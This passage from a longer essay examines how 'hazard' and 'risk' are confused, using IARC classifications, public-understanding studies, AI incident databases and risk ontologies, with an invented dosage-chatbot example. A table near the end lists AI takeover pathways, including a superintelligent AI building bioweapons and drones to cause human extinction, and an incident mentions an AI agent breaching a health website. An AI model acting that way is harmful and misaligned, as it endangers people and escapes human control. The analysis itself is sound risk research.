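The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances and activities by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. In October 2015 it announced that processed meat belongs in Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", mainly because of strong evidence that it causes colorectal cancer (IARC, 2015). The evidence for red meat was weaker, and 22 experts from 10 countries placed it in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", according to UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015).

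The IARC groups rank substances by how certain it is that they can cause cancer. IARC (2018) explains that the groups don't measure how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure, so two substances in one group may carry very different risks. Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* gives a well-known example: processed meat is in the same group as tobacco, although smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon.

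IARC's own wording hasn't always kept hazard and risk separate. Its series of evaluations long had "risks" in its title. IARC acknowledges this in the preamble and states there that the series evaluates hazards, in a passage quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *IARC adds to ‘risk’ vs ‘hazard’ confusion*.

The other entries in a group can also affect how dangerous an item seems. In 2011 IARC classified the radiation from mobile phones as "possibly carcinogenic", in Group 2B. Understanding Uncertainty describes how newspapers explained this by naming other members of the group. Phones sounded dangerous next to exhaust fumes and DDT, and harmless next to coffee and talcum powder. These comparisons were all correct, but none showed how dangerous phones were. A mixed list of AI risks invites the same kind of comparison, for example if "extinction" and "confusing instructions" appear together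 without any estimates.

People selling a product can also use the distinction between hazard and risk to make it sound safer. After IARC's announcement about meat, the Canadian Meat Council stressed that IARC identifies hazards even when the risks are very low (Alberta Farmer Express, *Cancer ‘hazard’ not a cancer ‘risk,’ meat industry cautions*). This was accurate, but "a hazard, not a risk" can sound as if somebody had measured the risk and found it small, and a hazard classification doesn't measure the risk. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by calling a dangerous capability "only a hazard".

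Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the uncertainties*, note that IARC classifies the artificial sweetener aspartame as possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B), while WHO still considers up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day to be safe. That is 2.8 grams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. The two statements are compatible because IARC's is about whether aspartame could cause cancer at all (hazard), and WHO's is about how much people can safely consume (risk).

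The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate was harder to resolve. IARC called it probably carcinogenic in 2015, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. In 2016, an expert panel of WHO and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. The panel's conclusion is compatible with IARC's, since food may contain too little of a carcinogen to matter. But EFSA and IARC disagreed about the hazard itself, so the distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the dispute.

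### What experts and the public mean by the words

Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) commissioned two studies because it suspected that the words were causing misunderstandings. For the first, *Communication of Risk and Hazard from the Angle of Different Stakeholders* (2010), Scheer, Gold and colleagues questioned 53 experts from public authorities, industry, and consumer and environmental groups, interviewing 26 and inviting the other 27 to group discussions.

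The interviewees rated from 1 to 7 how important several features were for "risk" and for "hazard". Most clearly linked the probability of damage to risk, as toxicologists do, but they saw the *scale* of damage more as a feature of a hazard than of a risk. Obi and colleagues similarly gave each of their robot's hazards a severity. A severity score for "flawed training data" may therefore look natural to many experts, even though no harm has been named.

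About 40% of the interviewees made no clear distinction. This figure needs some caution because it represents only about ten people, and because Scheer and colleagues counted a distinction as clear only if the two ratings differed by at least 4 points. Somebody who gave probability a 7 for risk and a 4 for hazard would not meet this strict threshold. The interviews were also in German, and some experts said the two words differ more in English.

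The experts' explanations are more convincing than the percentage. Nearly all the experts from public authorities used the toxicological definitions. Among those from industry and from consumer and environmental groups, some reversed the definitions and some treated the words as synonyms. If people from all three groups fill in the same register, one column could therefore contain opposite meanings, even if everyone is careful.

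Some of the differences were deliberate. According to BfR's *"Risk" or "hazard"?* (2010), a press release about both studies, people sometimes chose a term to make a danger seem larger or smaller. *The Distinction Between Risk and Hazard* (Scheer, Benighaus and colleagues, 2014) also treats the problem as partly strategic. A glossary can therefore clear up misunderstandings but won't stop people who benefit from the confusion.

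The second study tested people without special training. BfR's *Evaluation of communication on the differences between risk and hazard* reports an online experiment with 477 participants and concludes that the public can hardly tell a message about a hazard from one about a risk. Participants were visitors to BfR's website, according to BfR's *Evaluation on communication about the differences between “hazard” and “risk”* (2009). They were probably more interested in the subject than most people, so the general public may find the distinction even harder. The distinction did matter to participants once somebody had pointed it out.

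A 2019 EU regulation on food safety refers to ambiguity in how the public perceives the difference between hazard and risk, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for EFSA by Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021).

*Framing effects in risk communication messages* (Freudenstein, Croft and colleagues, 2020) tested whether confusing hazard with risk changes how dangerous people think something is. One group read IARC's original press release about mobile phones. A second read a version with added text presenting it as a risk assessment, and a third read one with added text presenting it as hazard identification. Fewer people in the third group thought that IARC had assessed the risk, but all three groups thought phones equally risky.

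Freudenstein and colleagues then compared readers by what they believed, regardless of which version they had read. Those who thought IARC had only identified a hazard considered phones less risky. The paper concludes that understanding the distinction is important. That may be true, but this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who already worry less about phones may be more willing to believe that IARC found only a hazard. The experiment suggests that a few explanatory sentences can correct readers' understanding of what a document is without changing how worried they are.

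Surveys can also mix the terms. Brynskog and colleagues asked 1,520 people in Sweden whether various things "increase the risk of developing cancer", and reported a "yes" as a belief that the thing is carcinogenic. About half said yes to burnt food. Someone who believes burnt food contains a carcinogen, but too little to matter, could have answered either way.

None of these studies used a list of AI risks, so they can't show how often people misread one. But given their results, readers are unlikely to all interpret an undefined "risk" column the same way. Even CSET's annotators, who had a written framework, did not always agree on what counted as harm.

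### Does it matter when people are only brainstorming?

Some of the German experts found the distinction useful for assessing dangers but irrelevant for communicating them, and others found it irrelevant in practice. Someone running a workshop about the chatbot could say the same. If a nurse suggests "old drug data" and a lawyer "overdose", debating which is the hazard would waste time and might discourage the next person from speaking.

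This is largely right, because double counting, inconsistent scores and misjudged safeguards all require somebody to attach numbers or compare rows, and a list of ideas involves neither. IARC's preamble also gives a reason to write down hazards before anyone knows the risk. IARC includes hazards with very low risks because new uses or unforeseen exposures could raise those risks. Similarly, an error in the chatbot's data about a rare medicine may endanger nobody in the first hospital to use it, but it could become serious when a specialist clinic buys the same software.

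The missing strokes are an exception, because a brainstorming session is meant to find missing harms. If everyone keeps naming new causes of overdoses, the list grows but still leaves out the patient who takes too little. The person running the workshop can deal with this by asking "Who else could get hurt?" without explaining Guide 51.

Workshops also tend to end with participants rating the items, using stickers or scores. If the risk manager copies the notes into a spreadsheet and adds a column for severity, Anna and Ben, who weren't at the workshop, have to rate "old drug data" and "overdose" as separate rows, even though the nurse and the lawyer may have meant the same patient.

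## Can counts of incidents show how large a risk is?

A risk manager who is tired of arguing about scores could count real incidents instead. That would at least limit the argument to things that happened. But the number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that somebody records

Only "incidents per use" belongs to the risk, and it covers only the probability. Severity doesn't appear in the formula at all.

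### An invented example: twice the incidents, half the risk

The numbers here are invented. Fifty hospitals use the dosage chatbot. In year 1 it answers 5 million questions and injures 100 patients, the familiar rate of 1 in 50,000, and the hospitals report 20 of those injuries to a public database. The company then halves the injury rate, yet in year 2 the hospitals report 40 injuries. The increase in reports has at least two possible explanations.

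| | Year 1 | Year 2, if use grew | Year 2, if reporting improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| Chance of injury per answer | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Injuries | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Share reported | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 40 | 40 |

If use grew, the chatbot injured twice as many patients as before, but if the hospitals just got better at reporting, it injured half as many. A patient deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know the chance of injury per answer, while a health ministry planning hospital beds needs the number of injuries, and neither can be worked out from the 40 reports alone. The count also doesn't show severity, since it would be the same for 40 days of nausea as for 39 days of nausea and a death.

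The total also depends on what the editors treat as one incident. If a misread decimal point leads to 30 patients getting the same tenfold overdose in one week, an editor could enter this once or 30 times. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem, along with how to count harm from one model that many organisations have deployed separately. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that the AI Incident Database had 4,406 media reports about 869 incidents in January 2025, so counting reports instead of incidents would make the total about five times as large.

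Many incidents never reach a database; according to slides on NIST's website, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. Companies can't rely on software alone to notice incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Other incidents are reported late. The AI Incident Database has a chart of the delay between each incident and the first report about it. This delay will tend to make the most recent months look safer than they were.

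### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news reports and on editors to review them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from that database and uses a language model to classify them. The third large source, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, searches the news automatically.

| | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Incident Tracker | OECD monitor |
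|---|---|---|---|
| Latest figure | 988 incidents with MIT risk labels (July 2026) | 1,600 incidents (November 2026) | about 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| Who finds the events | volunteers and members of the public | the same people | software that scans the news |
| Who assigns the categories | a language model, for the MIT labels | a language model | language models |
| Does the total include events without harm? | yes, near harm, but not "issues" | the same | yes, all AI hazards in the OECD sense |

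The OECD's total is about twelve times MIT's, but this doesn't mean that the OECD has found twelve times as much harm. Of the 16 latest entries in its monitor on one day in November, six were hazards, though 16 entries are too few to estimate the share in the whole collection. Two of the six, neither of them a narrow escape, were a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres.

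OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the monitor adds such entries. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, based first on a summary and then on the articles. Each event gets the most common label among its articles. If one article reports an injury and two only discuss what might happen next, the event could therefore be labelled a hazard.

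The monitor's explanations can also contradict its summaries. According to one summary, hackers in Hyderabad used AI agents and caused significant financial fraud. The explanation below it says that no harm has occurred and labels the event a hazard.

Late coverage can create duplicate entries, because the monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. For example, an entry dated 10 November is about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, but the monitor labels it an incident because an OpenAI agent had breached a government health website in June. If the June coverage also produced an entry, the monitor has counted the breach twice.

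### Are incidents becoming more common?

Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had more reports than all of 2024. But if people's use of AI systems doubled each year, a 50% annual rise in incidents would mean 25% fewer incidents per use each year.

In a conference abstract, OECD (2026) compares incidents with all AI-related events in the news. It finds that the number of incidents in the OECD's monitor is rising but their share of AI news is stable. By November, the OECD reported on the monitor's front page that the share had fallen. This comparison helps correct for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for growing use, because a product launch adds to the AI news however many people use the product.

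Trends in the mix of incidents need similar care. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind the repository and the tracker, finds that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from unreliable systems fell. The falling share doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable. If unreliable systems cause 100 incidents every year while frauds rise from 100 to 300, the unreliable systems' share of the combined total drops from a half to a quarter. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its entries into 14 themes and states that it measures each theme's share of media coverage.

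### How well can a language model sort incidents?

The MIT group warns in *How is AI harming us?* that reporting is voluntary, so the sample is biased, and that nobody has completed a systematic check of the tracker's classifications. The group began such a check with a pilot, described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on joint labels. The team compared the classifications of eight language models with these labels.

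The experts' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched or beat this level, but it is a low standard. Anyone weighting incidents by severity would have to rely on ratings that experts often disagree about.

The models had the most trouble with the risk levels of the EU's AI Act, on which four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five classifications. This shows that such accuracy is possible, but the team had used the same ten incidents to improve the instructions. The accuracy may not hold for the other 1,590 incidents, so the next step is a larger study.

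### Risk categories as labels for past events

Even a perfect classifier would have to cope with categories that people wrote for a different purpose. MIT's categories describe risks in documents, many of which have never led to an incident. The AI Incident Database uses them for events that have already happened. Its five most common subdomains are:

| Subdomain | Incidents | What the name describes |
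|---|---|---|
| lack of capability or robustness | 253 | a flaw |
| fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | a malicious use |
| unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | a harm |
| false or misleading information | 105 | an output |
| disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | a malicious use |

A single overdose could count under either "lack of capability" or "false information", so the ranking depends partly on which one the classifier picks. Other categories hardly apply to incidents. For example, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" describes a condition, so an incident can only show that a system has such capabilities.

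On timing, the classifier placed 958 of the 988 incidents (97%) after deployment, compared with 62% of the entries in MIT's repository of risks. An incident usually comes at the end of a harm pathway, even when the pathway began during development, so this difference doesn't mean that development is safer than researchers think.

The AI Act's risk levels are even less suited to classifying past events, because the Act assigns them largely by a system's purpose, before any harm occurs. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classes 3% of incidents as "unacceptable" and 35% as high-risk. But a high-risk recruitment tool might have done trivial damage, while a chatbot in a lower category might have contributed to a death.

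Sidhu and colleagues list this mismatch between forward-looking categories and past events as an open problem. The shared labels are still useful because someone who reads about a risk in the repository can look up real cases of it. They mislead only readers who treat the number of cases as a measure of the size of the risk. In its guidance for AI assistants that use its data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says to "distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks".

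### What 499 incidents with generative AI had in common

Classifying incidents by hand takes longer but allows more detail. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because it is automatic and uses a broader definition. Two researchers recorded who suffered in each incident, up to two kinds of harm, and every "failure mode" that contributed. They discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

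| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| use | 301 | malicious use (198) |
| development and evaluation | 118 | hallucination, where a system presents false claims as facts (56) |
| design | 112 | problematic collection and use of data (86) |
| release | 9 | a use that the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

The numbers add up to more than 499 because some incidents involved several failures. For example, when a lawyer gives a court false information from a chatbot, both the hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check it contribute to the incident.

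Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that hadn't used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, most victims were users. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, because the user of a deepfake tool is often the attacker. But the earlier analysis used language models to classify the incidents, so the method may explain some of the difference.

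Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents, but its share of all the harm that generative AI does may be different, because some incidents are more likely to be reported than others. A fake video of a chief executive is newsworthy, while an employee who secretly lets a chatbot write a report and gets the figures wrong has good reason not to tell anyone. Li and colleagues discuss both biases, and also mention the slow damage that databases of single events tend to miss.

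The researchers also assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether anybody had suffered harm. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded somebody to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed that this was the wrong decision. In the dosage chatbot example, researchers following this rule could record 20 injuries for 20 patients with an unchecked wrong answer and an unknown outcome, when the real number is 2. The study is therefore better evidence of how generative AI can hurt people than of how often it does.

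### Do developers and researchers worry about the wrong things?

Rao and colleagues compared incidents with the risks that developers and researchers had written down in advance. They took the developers' descriptions of risks from model cards, which accompany AI models on Hugging Face, and the researchers' from an earlier version of the MIT repository.

They define risk as "the chance of harm" and harm as a risk that has caused damage. This definition of risk leaves out severity, so a clumsy translation and a fatal overdose would be equal risks if they were equally likely. The two definitions also make a warning and an accident look like two stages of the same item, so comparing their percentages seems natural.

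In July 2024, Hugging Face had 461,181 models with cards, of which 64,116 had a section on risks. Rao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from these sections and sort them into MIT's seven domains. They also used a language model to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and used MIT's existing labels for 967 risks identified by researchers. The results for five of the domains were as follows.

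| Domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Most of the developers' risks fell into the other two domains, with 44% about discrimination and toxicity and 37% about system failures and limitations. These two domains made up 27% and 24% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers have "blind spots" for malicious use and misinformation.

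For developers and malicious use, the gap is large enough to be worth acting on. A developer who has written about bias and accuracy but never considered fraud can learn from the incidents that fraud is common enough to make the news. Someone releasing a model that "outputs realistic faces", as one catalogue entry puts it, should ask who might misuse those faces.

The smaller gaps are less certain. When Rao and colleagues tested the language model on risks that MIT's team had labelled by hand, it agreed with 83% of the labels. When it disagreed, it most often put the risk under malicious use (32 risks) or misinformation (26). A language model labelled the incidents and people labelled the researchers' risks, so some of the gap between incidents and risks in these two domains could come from the labelling.

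Copying could distort the developers' figures too, since 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison because the same harm can appear in several news reports. But the AI Incident Database merges such reports into one incident, so only the developers' figures count repeats. The effect may be small, because the two largest domains have the same shares in the catalogue without duplicates.

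The comparison can't show that researchers exaggerate socioeconomic and environmental harms. These harms often develop slowly and may never be reported in the news, and Rao and colleagues describe the researchers' attention to them as forward-looking. A researcher who names 20 risks, one of them environmental damage, isn't predicting that it will cause 5% of the harm. A correct warning can also prevent the incidents it describes. If pharmacists read about the dosage chatbot's errors and catch every one, the database will contain no overdoses.

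### When nothing has happened yet

Databases contain least about harms that have never occurred. Suppose the chatbot has given 100,000 answers and nobody has died. By a rule of thumb in statistics, if an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, because

(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ 0.05

so even at that probability there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events. Here 3/n is 3 in 100,000. A year without deaths is thus compatible with a chatbot that kills three patients in an average year. For a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic, the rule offers even less comfort, since there haven't been 100,000 comparable trials and each new model changes the conditions.

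Near misses can help because there are more of them. The original chatbot gives 100,000 answers a year, exposing about 20 patients to an unchecked wrong answer and injuring 2. If the cases are independent, there will usually be between 0 and 5 injuries a year and between 12 and 29 exposures. If the company halves the error rate, a fall from 2 injuries to 1 could easily be mistaken for chance, but a fall from 20 exposures to 10 is much harder to explain that way.

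The same method works for harms too rare to count. Suppose one patient a year receives an unchecked wrong dose of a chemotherapy drug, and 1 in 100 such doses is fatal. The hospital can then expect 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. But the 1 in 100 has to come from a source other than the hospital's own counts, such as research on the drug.

### What other industries have learned from near misses

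In a well-known example from aviation, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Washington's Dulles airport in the autumn of 1974 and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA flight made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 the American government started a confidential reporting system for such events, which NASA runs.

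The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reports of near misses, since aircraft, instruments and training also got better. The Dulles case shows that a single near miss can reveal a deadly fault, but not that the number of near misses predicts the number of crashes. People remember the case because a crash followed, and they rarely talk about near misses that led to nothing.

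A developer may replace an AI model within months, and the share of near misses that would have ended in harm can change with it, whereas the mountain near Dulles was a fixed hazard. A near miss is also evidence only about its own pathway to harm. For example, knowing that twenty patients tolerated too much painkiller does little to help estimate the chance that somebody will use the chatbot to poison a relative.

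Reporting bias affects near misses even more than injuries, because staff are more likely to forget a corrected prescription than to overlook a patient in intensive care. If the wards report more near misses, the chatbot may have become worse or the nurses may have become more willing to report them. A hospital that punishes wards with many near misses will soon receive fewer reports, without the chatbot becoming any safer.

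## How can the four be recorded separately, and at what cost?

A hospital that records corrected prescriptions, near misses and injuries in separate fields can at least see which of them has increased. Researchers have proposed similar ways to record AI risks. Some proposals list the sources of harm separately from the harms, while others link the two along a pathway.

### Separate lists of sources and harms

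*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues what can go wrong with general-purpose AI and what developers can do about it. The catalogue is in the public domain so that committees can copy its text into standards. Each item is labelled "risk source" or "risk management measure" and has a title and a description, which explains what the item is but not when to act on it.

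They say their risk sources correspond to what the MIT repository and two other collections call risks. This fits the MIT repository's headings, where hazards are the largest group.

Gipiškis and colleagues also criticise MIT's two taxonomies for not separating cause from effect, because the Domain Taxonomy includes causes, such as "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", as well as effects. In an appendix, they propose a taxonomy for harms only and a set of dimensions for sources only. The dimensions include whether the source is intentional, whether a human or an AI triggers it, and whether it is a capability or an inadequacy.

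The separation is only partly successful. The taxonomy of harms includes autonomous weapons and deepfakes, which harm nobody until someone uses them. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that the line between capability and inadequacy can blur, since a model's tendency to produce falsehoods helps it write fiction but makes it unreliable on facts. They also treat "hazard" and "hazardous situation" as essentially the same concept as "risk source". If the dosage chatbot's records followed this usage, the 100 dangerous answers and the 20 that reach a patient unchecked would have the same label, and the records would not show the effect of the pharmacists' checks.

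The appendix doesn't link particular sources to particular harms either. A reader can pick "biased training data" from one list and "discrimination" from the other, but has to work out the steps between them.

### Linked fields in the AI Risk Ontology

The links are the main contribution of the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* describes. In computing, an ontology is a machine-readable set of classes and of the relations between them. AIRO has 56 classes, and these are the ones that matter most here:

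| Class | What it holds | What it links to |
|---|---|---|
| risk source | something that can give rise to a risk; hazards and threats are two kinds of it | a risk |
| risk | a state of uncertainty about an AI system that could cause harm | a consequence |
| consequence | the direct outcome of the risk | an impact |
| impact | what the consequence does to people, society or the environment | whoever or whatever it affects |
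| risk control | a measure that detects, reduces or removes any of the above | whichever of them it acts on |

Likelihood and severity have their own classes. Soler Garrido and colleagues object to ISO's focus on organisations, and the distinction between consequence and impact is a response to that objection, since a consequence need not involve anyone outside the organisation.

A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies 402 more specific classes for these fields. It has 44 risk sources but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts, so it will help a company much more with naming causes than harms.

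### Spain's VioGén system, field by field

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score how likely an abuser is to attack the same victim again. The score helps determine whether the victim gets police protection. It depends on a questionnaire she answers when she reports the violence, and ambiguous questions or poor timing can distort the result. Officers may raise the score, but an external audit found that they usually trusted it despite warning signs.

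In 2022 Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, in *AIRO*, took this case from AIAAIC's repository and recorded two risks.

| Field | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| risk source | poor quality of the input data | no information |
| risk | inaccurate predictions | automation bias (people rely too much on a computer's output) |
| consequence | a victim at risk remains unprotected | officers don't change the score when they should |
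| impact | the victim suffers an assault | the same |
| severity of the impact | critical | critical |
| area of impact | the victim's safety | the same |
| control | officers can change the score | no information |

This is far more informative than the entry "biased policing algorithm", because a reader can see who might suffer, how, and what the police have done about it. The reader can also see that nobody has named a source or a control for the second risk.

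In Guide 51's terms, though, the most obvious hazard is the abuser, who doesn't appear in the table. VioGén is part of the protection against him, like the camera that stops the metal press. The victim's lack of protection, which the record lists as a consequence, is the hazardous situation, and the assault is the harm.

The two columns are also largely two parts of the same route to an assault, though they look like separate routes. A low score leaves a victim unprotected only if the officer doesn't correct it. Suppose the score is too low for 50 victims and officers fail to correct 45 of those scores. Then 45 victims lack protection for this reason, not the 95 you would get by adding the columns. The automation bias in the second column weakens the control in the first, but the table has no link between them.

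### What happens to the incident?

The VioGén case came from a collection of incidents, but its finished record doesn't contain an incident. *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, the ontology's documentation, lists no class for incidents, so a past case is recorded as a description of how a system works and what can result. The entry about an assault could refer to one attack, twenty attacks, or an attack that people only fear.

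AIRO's creators have contributed its concepts to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which fills this gap. A community group under the web standards body W3C maintains the vocabulary, but it is not an official W3C standard. *Risk Extension* (Esteves, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2025) adds a class for incidents to the vocabulary. It defines an incident as an event that has occurred, whereas a risk is theoretical. An incident also has a status, such as "ongoing", "suspected" or "near miss".

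The definition of the last status is slightly off because it describes a near miss as an incident that almost took place, but an incident is supposed to have taken place already. When a patient takes a double dose and tolerates it, the event has happened without causing injury.

### What the evaluation of AIRO tested

The AIRO ontology was checked with software for syntax and logic errors, common design mistakes, and how easily others could find and reuse it. It was also tested on whether it could answer the questions set for it, such as whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. It was then used to model three cases: VioGén, Uber's face recognition check for drivers, and an invented program that watches students during online exams.

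One scanner flagged that AIRO doesn't declare some of its classes mutually exclusive. The team didn't add the declarations because some classes can share members. That seems right, since a leaked record can be a harm on one pathway and a hazard on another.

But these tests concern the ontology as software. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* acknowledges that it uses few examples and doesn't apply AIRO in real-world settings. It also reports no test of whether two people would fill in the fields the same way. The Uber case suggests that they might not. Golpayegani and colleagues give the risk as "inaccuracy in identifying" drivers from ethnic minorities and the consequence as the failure to identify some of them. These are nearly the same, and another analyst could easily have put the inaccuracy under "hazard" and the drivers' dismissal under "consequence".

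### Scenarios with probabilities

An ontology can record a probability but doesn't explain how to estimate it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* therefore argues for combining scenarios with estimates. A well-formed scenario includes the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where a safeguard can work or fail, and the final harm. The analyst then adds a likelihood and a severity, much as in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

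Engineers have standard diagrams for this. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards, joining the causes with AND or OR. For VioGén, "low score" AND "no correction" leave a victim unprotected, and the AND shows that preventing either one is enough. An event tree starts from a first event and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could succeed or fail. For the dosage chatbot, it would start with a wrong answer and branch on whether somebody catches it, then on whether the patient tolerates the dose.

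Multiplying along the branches works only if each probability takes account of the steps before it. The paper complains that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect this. Suppose half of the chatbot's 100 wrong answers are large errors, which would injure 19% of the patients who followed them, and half are small errors, which would injure 1%. The average is 10%. Pharmacists miss only 1 of the 50 large errors but 19 of the 50 small ones, so they miss 20% overall. An analyst who multiplies the averages gets

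100 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 injuries a year

but the correct figure is

1 × 0.19 + 19 × 0.01 = 0.38

The averages are accurate, yet the answer is about five times too high, because the errors that pharmacists miss are mostly the harmless ones. (The original example avoids this, since its 10% refers only to patients who received an unchecked answer.)

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes out scenarios for much larger dangers, without estimates.

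| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | a model with the relevant capabilities | somebody releases an agent | mass injury and death |
| cyber offence | a model that can carry out cyberattacks | a cyberattack | damage to critical infrastructure, among others |
| sudden loss of control | a superintelligent AI | the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | human extinction |
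| gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | people lose their autonomy |
| environmental risk | data centres that use a lot of energy | growing use of carbon-intensive energy | environmental harm |
| geopolitical risk | an unstable international situation | almost anything | war |

This format is useful because it shows where somebody could intervene. For biological weapons, a developer can limit the model's capabilities, and a government can prepare for a pandemic. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is an AI that does many jobs well. Most people want such an AI, so Chin expects most of the safeguards to come later in the pathway, such as making sure that people who lose their jobs can still afford to live.

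Some pathways have more evidence behind them than others. The one for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, as Chin acknowledges. Each pathway is only one scenario among many, so a safeguard that blocks it doesn't necessarily reduce the overall risk by much.

### The dosage chatbot as a linked record

The chatbot's maker can now replace its mixed register with six linked entries. In this invented version, 15 of the 20 unchecked wrong answers each year reach patients at home, and 5 enter treatment plans on a ward at night, when no pharmacist is on duty.

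| Entry | Type | Content | Linked to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | hazard | the chatbot gives a dangerously wrong dose, 100 times a year | – |
| B | hazardous situation | a patient at home has the wrong dose and nobody has checked it, 15 times a year | A |
| C | hazardous situation | the wrong dose is in a treatment plan at night and nobody has checked it, 5 times a year | A |
| D | harm | an injury to the patient from the wrong dose | B, C |
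| E | estimate of the risk | 2 injuries a year: 1.5 cases of nausea, 0.49 stays in hospital and 0.01 deaths | the whole pathway |
| F | incident | on 3 March a patient at home takes double her dose and goes to hospital | A, B, D |

If 8% of the patients in B and 16% of those in C suffer an injury, the estimate in E is

15 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.16 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2

The expected injuries appear only once, so nobody can add them up three times. The March event is evidence for the estimate but doesn't increase it by one. A safeguard changes only the entries it affects. Suppose a night pharmacist would catch four of the five wrong doses on the ward. That leaves one patient a year in situation C, and the estimate falls to 1.2 + 0.16 = 1.36 injuries. Cleaner data that halved the number of wrong answers would instead reduce the estimate to 1. This time the data are the better choice, because a pharmacist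 who works only at night on the ward can't help the patients at home.

AIRO could hold most of this record under different labels. If the company followed the VioGén example, the wrong dose would go under "risk", the unchecked dose under "consequence" and the injury under "impact". The company would need the class from the Data Privacy Vocabulary to record the incident.

### Is it worth the work?

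Recording the four separately would take time. At 20 minutes per linked record, the MIT repository's 1,725 entries would take 575 hours, and whoever did the work would often have to guess who uses the system and who could get hurt. Gipiškis and colleagues, who have compiled a long catalogue themselves, see no obviously best way to arrange one and consider completeness more important. Linking entries would leave less time to look for missed harms, such as those to patients who take too little of a blood thinner.

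For a checklist, they are probably right. The work makes more sense for the few entries that somebody will score or spend money on, and there it saves some of the effort later, because the chatbot's maker writes down the injury once and links every new hazardous situation to it. If the chatbot is a high-risk system under the AI Act, the company has to document its risks anyway.

Analysts may also disagree about where a pathway starts. One may start with the wrong dose and another with the outdated drug data that led to it. Chin concedes that telling hazards from other risk sources is partly subjective, and chooses capabilities as the hazard because they can do good as well as harm. Esteves and colleagues keep one list of concepts that can take different roles in different cases. Human error, for instance, is a risk source when a programmer introduces a bug and a risk when a user might delete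 important data by accident.

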